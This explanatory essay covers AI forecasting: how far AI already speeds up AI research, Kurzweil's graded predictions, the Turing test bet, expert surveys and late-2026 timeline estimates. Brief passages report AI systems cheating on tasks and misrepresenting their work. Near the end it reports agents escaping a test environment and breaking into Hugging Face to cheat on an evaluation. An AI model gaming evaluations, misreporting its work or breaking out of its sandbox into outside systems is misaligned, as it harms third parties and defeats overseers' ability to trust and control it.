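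One automated system has generated research ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. One accepted paper shows that a system can carry out every step of a research project, but not how often the results are good enough to be useful.

AI has also slightly sped up the training of other models. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent, as Whitfill and Wu mention. It would take about 70 such savings to halve the training time.

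The best systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and then people have to step in. GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can complete in hours or days. Benchmark scores can also overstate how useful a system is. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that many fixes that pass SWE-bench, the test based on real bugs, wouldn't be accepted into the software they are meant to repair.

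### How much faster is research already?

Laboratories more often report how much of their work AI does than how much faster they get results. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. This share is a poor measure of how much faster research is going, because writing code is only part of research and AI may write code that nobody would otherwise have needed.

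A better indicator is the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic put it at 1 per cent in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. To work this out, the company divided its model development into 378 kinds of task and weighted them by staff time. If the 26 per cent would otherwise have taken staff that share of their time, people can now concentrate on the other 74 per cent, and the same staff get through

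1 / 0.74 = 1.35

times as much work. AI also helps with the rest. If it makes people 1.5 times as fast there, the total doubles.

Doubling the labour less than doubles progress, because the laboratory still has the same chips for experiments. With the equal weights used in the table for σ, 1.35 to 2 times as much labour makes research about 15 to 45 per cent faster. These figures are rough, and the assumption about how much AI helps with the remaining work could be well off, but they suggest a real speed-up far short of an explosion, at least as of August 2026. The share of autonomous work was rising so quickly that the figure may already be out of date. When the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its forecasts in November, it relied mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

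For a speed-up to become an explosion, progress would have to keep accelerating even if the company hired nobody and bought no chips. Chan and colleagues say the gains from automation haven't reached that point, but newer systems are probably approaching it. They also call the companies' reports incomplete and uneven. To estimate r properly, outsiders would need to know how each company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

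### One company's data centres

All of this could happen without the public using the AI. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use better software in its own research almost immediately, whereas new chips can take years to design and manufacture.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Copies of one model would also share many blind spots, so 20 million of them would be less useful than 20 million different people.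 Even so, the leading companies each employ only thousands of researchers.

The public matters to this process mainly as a source of money. Once a company has its data centres, it can decide how much computing power to sell and how much to keep for research. If its AI researchers were improving quickly, it might well choose to sell less. Laboratories already use new systems internally before they release them, so much of the acceleration could happen before outsiders knew about it.

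Cheap versions would probably come later. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years.

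## How have the predictions fared, and what do forecasters expect now?

Ray Kurzweil has published predictions with target dates since 1990, long enough for other people to check many of them. Nobody can yet check AI researchers' forecasts for 2027 or 2030, but many of the same researchers also made forecasts for 2025 and 2026.

### Kurzweil's marks for 2009 and 2019

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His admirers still quote the combined share of the first two groups, 86 per cent. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* examines an earlier count, in which he gave himself 102 out of 108, or 94 per cent.

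Stuart Armstrong, who studies predictions about AI, wanted a second opinion on Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group of volunteers, from the website Youtopia, rated them separately. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers.

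| Predictions for | Who marked them | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partly correct |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 24% | 65% |

Kurzweil accepts predictions that came true late, which explains a little of the difference. He had predicted that the top supercomputer of 2009 would do 20 million billion calculations a second. IBM was building one for 2012, and he considered that close enough because the book gave its predictions by decade. But without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, his score would still be 78 per cent, nearly twice the volunteers' figure.

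More of the difference comes from how generously he read his own words. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct because people carried iPods in their shirt pockets or wore them on their sleeves. He also counted cameras and music players as computers to defend his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards. Anyone who takes "computer" to mean a laptop would mark both predictions false.

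The score also depends on how Kurzweil's statements are divided into predictions. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got one point out of two. One grader who required every part of a prediction to be right gave him a score of only 10 to 20 per cent.

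None of these percentages is adjusted for how difficult the predictions were. The volunteers gave their highest accuracy rating for 2019 to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue. The five predictions that every volunteer marked false were all about virtual reality, such as phone calls that routinely project three-dimensional images into the eye. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. That seems fair, since many of the predictions were so specific that random guesses would rarely have come true.

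Kurzweil's types of mistakes are more useful than his average accuracy for judging his predictions for 2029 and 2045. Readers of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil did better on software than on hardware or biology. By 2019 neural networks were in wide use, as he had predicted, but manufacturers still made chips from silicon rather than carbon nanotubes. He had also predicted that most meetings and most teaching would happen remotely, which was false in 2019 but became true in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had been ready for years, but most people hadn't wanted to use it for this.

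Kurzweil still expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, according to an early 2026 article by Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him. The article, *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*, advertises an event with Kurzweil and doesn't mention the independent scores.

### A $20,000 bet on the Turing test

In 2002 Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, put up $20,000 for a bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The money, with interest, will go to a foundation of the winner's choice. Kapor doubted that a machine could pass, because people learn much of what they know by having bodies and living among other people.

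The bet requires a much stricter test than a casual chat. Three judges each interview three people and one computer, spending two hours with each candidate. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer has to rank at least as high as two of the three people. The bet stays open until the end of 2029 unless a machine passes first.

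Language models have already passed an easier version of the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, tested four systems on 284 students and online recruits. Each judge typed to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges who couldn't tell the two apart would pick the machine half the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73 per cent of the time when Jones and Bergen told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56 per cent of the time when it had the same instructions.

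Without a character to play, GPT-4.5 won only 36 per cent. GPT-4o, also without one, won 21 per cent, slightly less than the 23 per cent for ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, so the test evidently measures how human a machine seems rather than what it can do.

Passing a five-minute test with an ordinary judge is therefore weak evidence that a machine could pass a two-hour test with a judge who is trying to identify it. Today's models are much better than GPT-4.5, and Kurzweil has a good chance of winning his bet. He could still lose if the judges recognize the machine because it knows too much. A win could also come before any machine matches people at most intellectual work.

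Kurzweil has allowed for narrowly losing his bet with Kapor. In his film about the Singularity, an AI character called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil wrote that Kapor would win in that case, but that his own view of the future would still be "essentially correct", since his critics expect him to be wrong by decades or centuries.

### Do forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes?

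Some critics suspect that people who predict the Singularity put it just early enough to save themselves from dying. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. She compared each prediction with the year its author would turn 70, and her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that the years matched for all of them. Kevin Kelly turned this into the "Maes–Garreau law", named partly after the journalist Joel Garreau. According to the law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall on the latest date their authors could live to see.

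The pattern disappeared in a larger sample. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date they could compare with the predictor's life expectancy. Many of the dates fell well before the predictor's expected death, and many fell well after. Maes's list was short and was about copying minds, so it could have been accurate even if the law doesn't hold for AI predictions in general.

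Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of the predictions, whenever they were made, put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. This supports Charles Platt's complaint that AI was always about thirty years away. That complaint led Vinge to give a range of years for his own prediction.

The two best-known forecasters fit the law only loosely. Vinge, who died in 2024, gave a range from 2005, when he was 60, to 2030, when he would have been 85. Kurzweil will turn 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, although he hopes that medicine will let him live much longer. The law also can't explain forecasts for 2027, since nearly everyone making them can expect to be alive then.

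### Most recent forecasts were too slow

Most people who forecast AI progress in 2024 and 2025 underestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared many forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd included his own forecasts, some of which were badly wrong.

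| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
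| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The 2054 estimate comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It is the most embarrassing entry because they were wrong by about 28 years on a question close to their own field. Todd himself had given only a 7 per cent chance that AI would do it by the end of 2027.

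Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly return to its older, slower trend. He also projected test scores by adding the same number of points each time, although doubling is often a better guide when scores are low. If a score has risen from 2 to 4 per cent, two more doublings bring it to 16 per cent, while adding two points twice brings it to 8.

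AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd, because only one of the five forecasts it had settled by September came true. The correct one was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The website picks the loudest predictions, so its sample favours bold ones. Todd agrees that company leaders were too optimistic, though not by much. He estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

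The website marks as wrong a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025. This miss illustrates the delay, since the share at his own company had passed 80 per cent by May 2026. Another miss was Geoffrey Hinton's claim that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they do. Hospitals still employ radiologists, whose work also includes talking to patients and other doctors and taking responsibility for a diagnosis. Forecasters have tended to underestimate how soon AI will be able to do something in a test and overestimate how soon people will put it to use.

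### What researchers say depends on the question

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), with 2,778 participants, is still the largest survey that asks researchers to predict dates. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that, by 2047, unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the survey a year earlier, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2060.

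Other participants, asked about occupations instead of tasks, gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than human workers by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates for the two questions should be close, but they are 69 years apart. People who had thought the matter through would not be so sensitive to a change of wording, so either date is a poor basis for planning. The 13-year move between two surveys is more informative because the question stayed the same.

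### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Current forecasts use several milestones that are easy to confuse. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, predicts two of them. A company has a **superhuman AI researcher** when it would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. **Top-expert-dominating AI** is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work, so it corresponds closely to superintelligence.

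The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters that uses the older term AGI. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, AGI by LEAP's definition must outperform the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person would cost. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October. Its last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027", but it doesn't define the term, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether the prediction came true.

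In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports a new date from the forecasting group Sentinel. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Ege Erdil also gave forecasts in November. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the AI Futures Project has gone slightly too far.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029, from the author who expected it soonest | Likely in 2027 |
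| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | – | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | – | A little under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | At least the better part of a decade away | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | – | About 20% before 2029 |
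| Erdil | Full automation | – | Median of 2040 |
| LEAP panel (spring 2026) | AGI, as defined above | – | Median of 2050 |

Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree less than their dates of 2040 and 2027 suggest. Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI will be better than any expert before 2029, and the Project gives 35 to 65 per cent for roughly the same milestone before 2028. Someone who accepts Erdil's estimate still has to prepare for the possibility of superintelligence within about two years.

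The LEAP panel's median forecast for AGI is more than twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's forecast, even though LEAP's milestone requires less ability. LEAP's AGI needs to beat only the top tenth of experts, and only at 90 per cent of non-physical work. Its cost limit makes the milestone slightly harder to reach, but the price of a given AI ability has been falling about 13-fold a year. The gap may be partly due to timing, because the panel answered in April and May 2026, before AI's most important results in mathematics. Todd's comparison also suggests giving the panel members' long-range forecasts less weight, because many of their short-range ones underestimated the pace of progress.

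### Why the dates moved so fast

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. That December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Over the same months, co-author Eli Lifland's median forecast for AI that outperforms top experts moved from 2031 to 2035.

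Forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the authors, moved his forecast for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only a slight further change (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and the large jump came less than three months later.

Much of this movement comes from one assumption about how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all of that research. The authors lowered their estimate of this speed-up in 2025, which pushed their dates back. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than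 a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They then tried several ways to get from the new estimate to a date.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
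| Run the full model and keep only the cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

Four methods give dates within about 18 months of one another, but this isn't strong confirmation because the methods aren't independent. They rely mostly on a short run of recent data, much of it from Anthropic and some of it based on what staff believe about their own productivity. If that data overstates the speed-up, all four dates are too early. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3-fold and threefold, and at the low end AI would contribute only about 1.2-fold.

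Mowshowitz also points out that small errors matter a great deal when growth is exponential. Suppose some measure of automation has to rise tenfold. If it doubles every four months, that takes about 13 months and ends in late 2027. If it doubles every six months, it takes about 20 and ends in mid-2028. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving.

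*AI 2027* has so far predicted faster progress overall than has occurred, which gives some reason for caution. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable parts of the scenario were coming true at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75 per cent. That is still a good result for a scenario many people considered far-fetched. Revenue, however, was higher than predicted. The scenario had its largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

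Patel changed his mind mainly because of how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. He expects AI development to follow, although much of AI research is harder to check than a proof.

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though its authors are urging companies to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers also favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. If governments or companies did so, the forecast could fail even if the reasoning behind it was right.

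### Will institutions set the pace?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dispute how these forecasters frame the question. In November 2026 they set out a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive at the pace that people and organisations change. That pace, they say, depends on much more than what the models can do.

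Past forecasts suggest that capable technology can take years to change work and the economy. The technology for remote meetings existed for years before the pandemic brought it into wide use, and radiologists kept their jobs despite predictions that AI would replace them. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated AI's abilities but correctly expected that it would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

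Their argument is less decisive about whether superintelligence will arrive, because AI companies can use AI in their own research mostly without the outside approval that a hospital needs from regulators, insurers, doctors and patients. Kapoor and his co-authors take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. Much of that research is open-ended, and they consider AI weaker at open-ended work.

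Both sides could also be right. A laboratory might have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 while most offices, schools and hospitals changed little for years. Kapoor and his co-authors want governments to use those years to reform institutions, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. The AI Futures Project doubts there would be much time, because it expects the superhuman researcher to build something far more capable soon afterwards.

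### Has the Singularity already begun?

Altman and Musk both said in July 2026 that the Singularity had begun. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, traces the discussion to an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X, under a post about the break-in and other recent advances.

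Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the break-in didn't show this. In his view, a Singularity would require AI to choose its own goals and keep itself running. These agents were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

Neither Jackson's standard nor Altman's is official. Sanders notes that the Singularity has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date, so whether it has begun depends on the definition. If it means the point at which AI starts to speed up its own development, METR's estimate suggests that it has begun. If it means Vinge's machine of greater-than-human intelligence, the answer is unclear, because models now surpass people in some fields and fail at ordinary jobs in others. It hasn't begun on Nordhaus's definition, which is economic growth of more than 20 per cent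 a year, or on Kurzweil's, which requires the world to add a billion times the intelligence of all humanity in a year.
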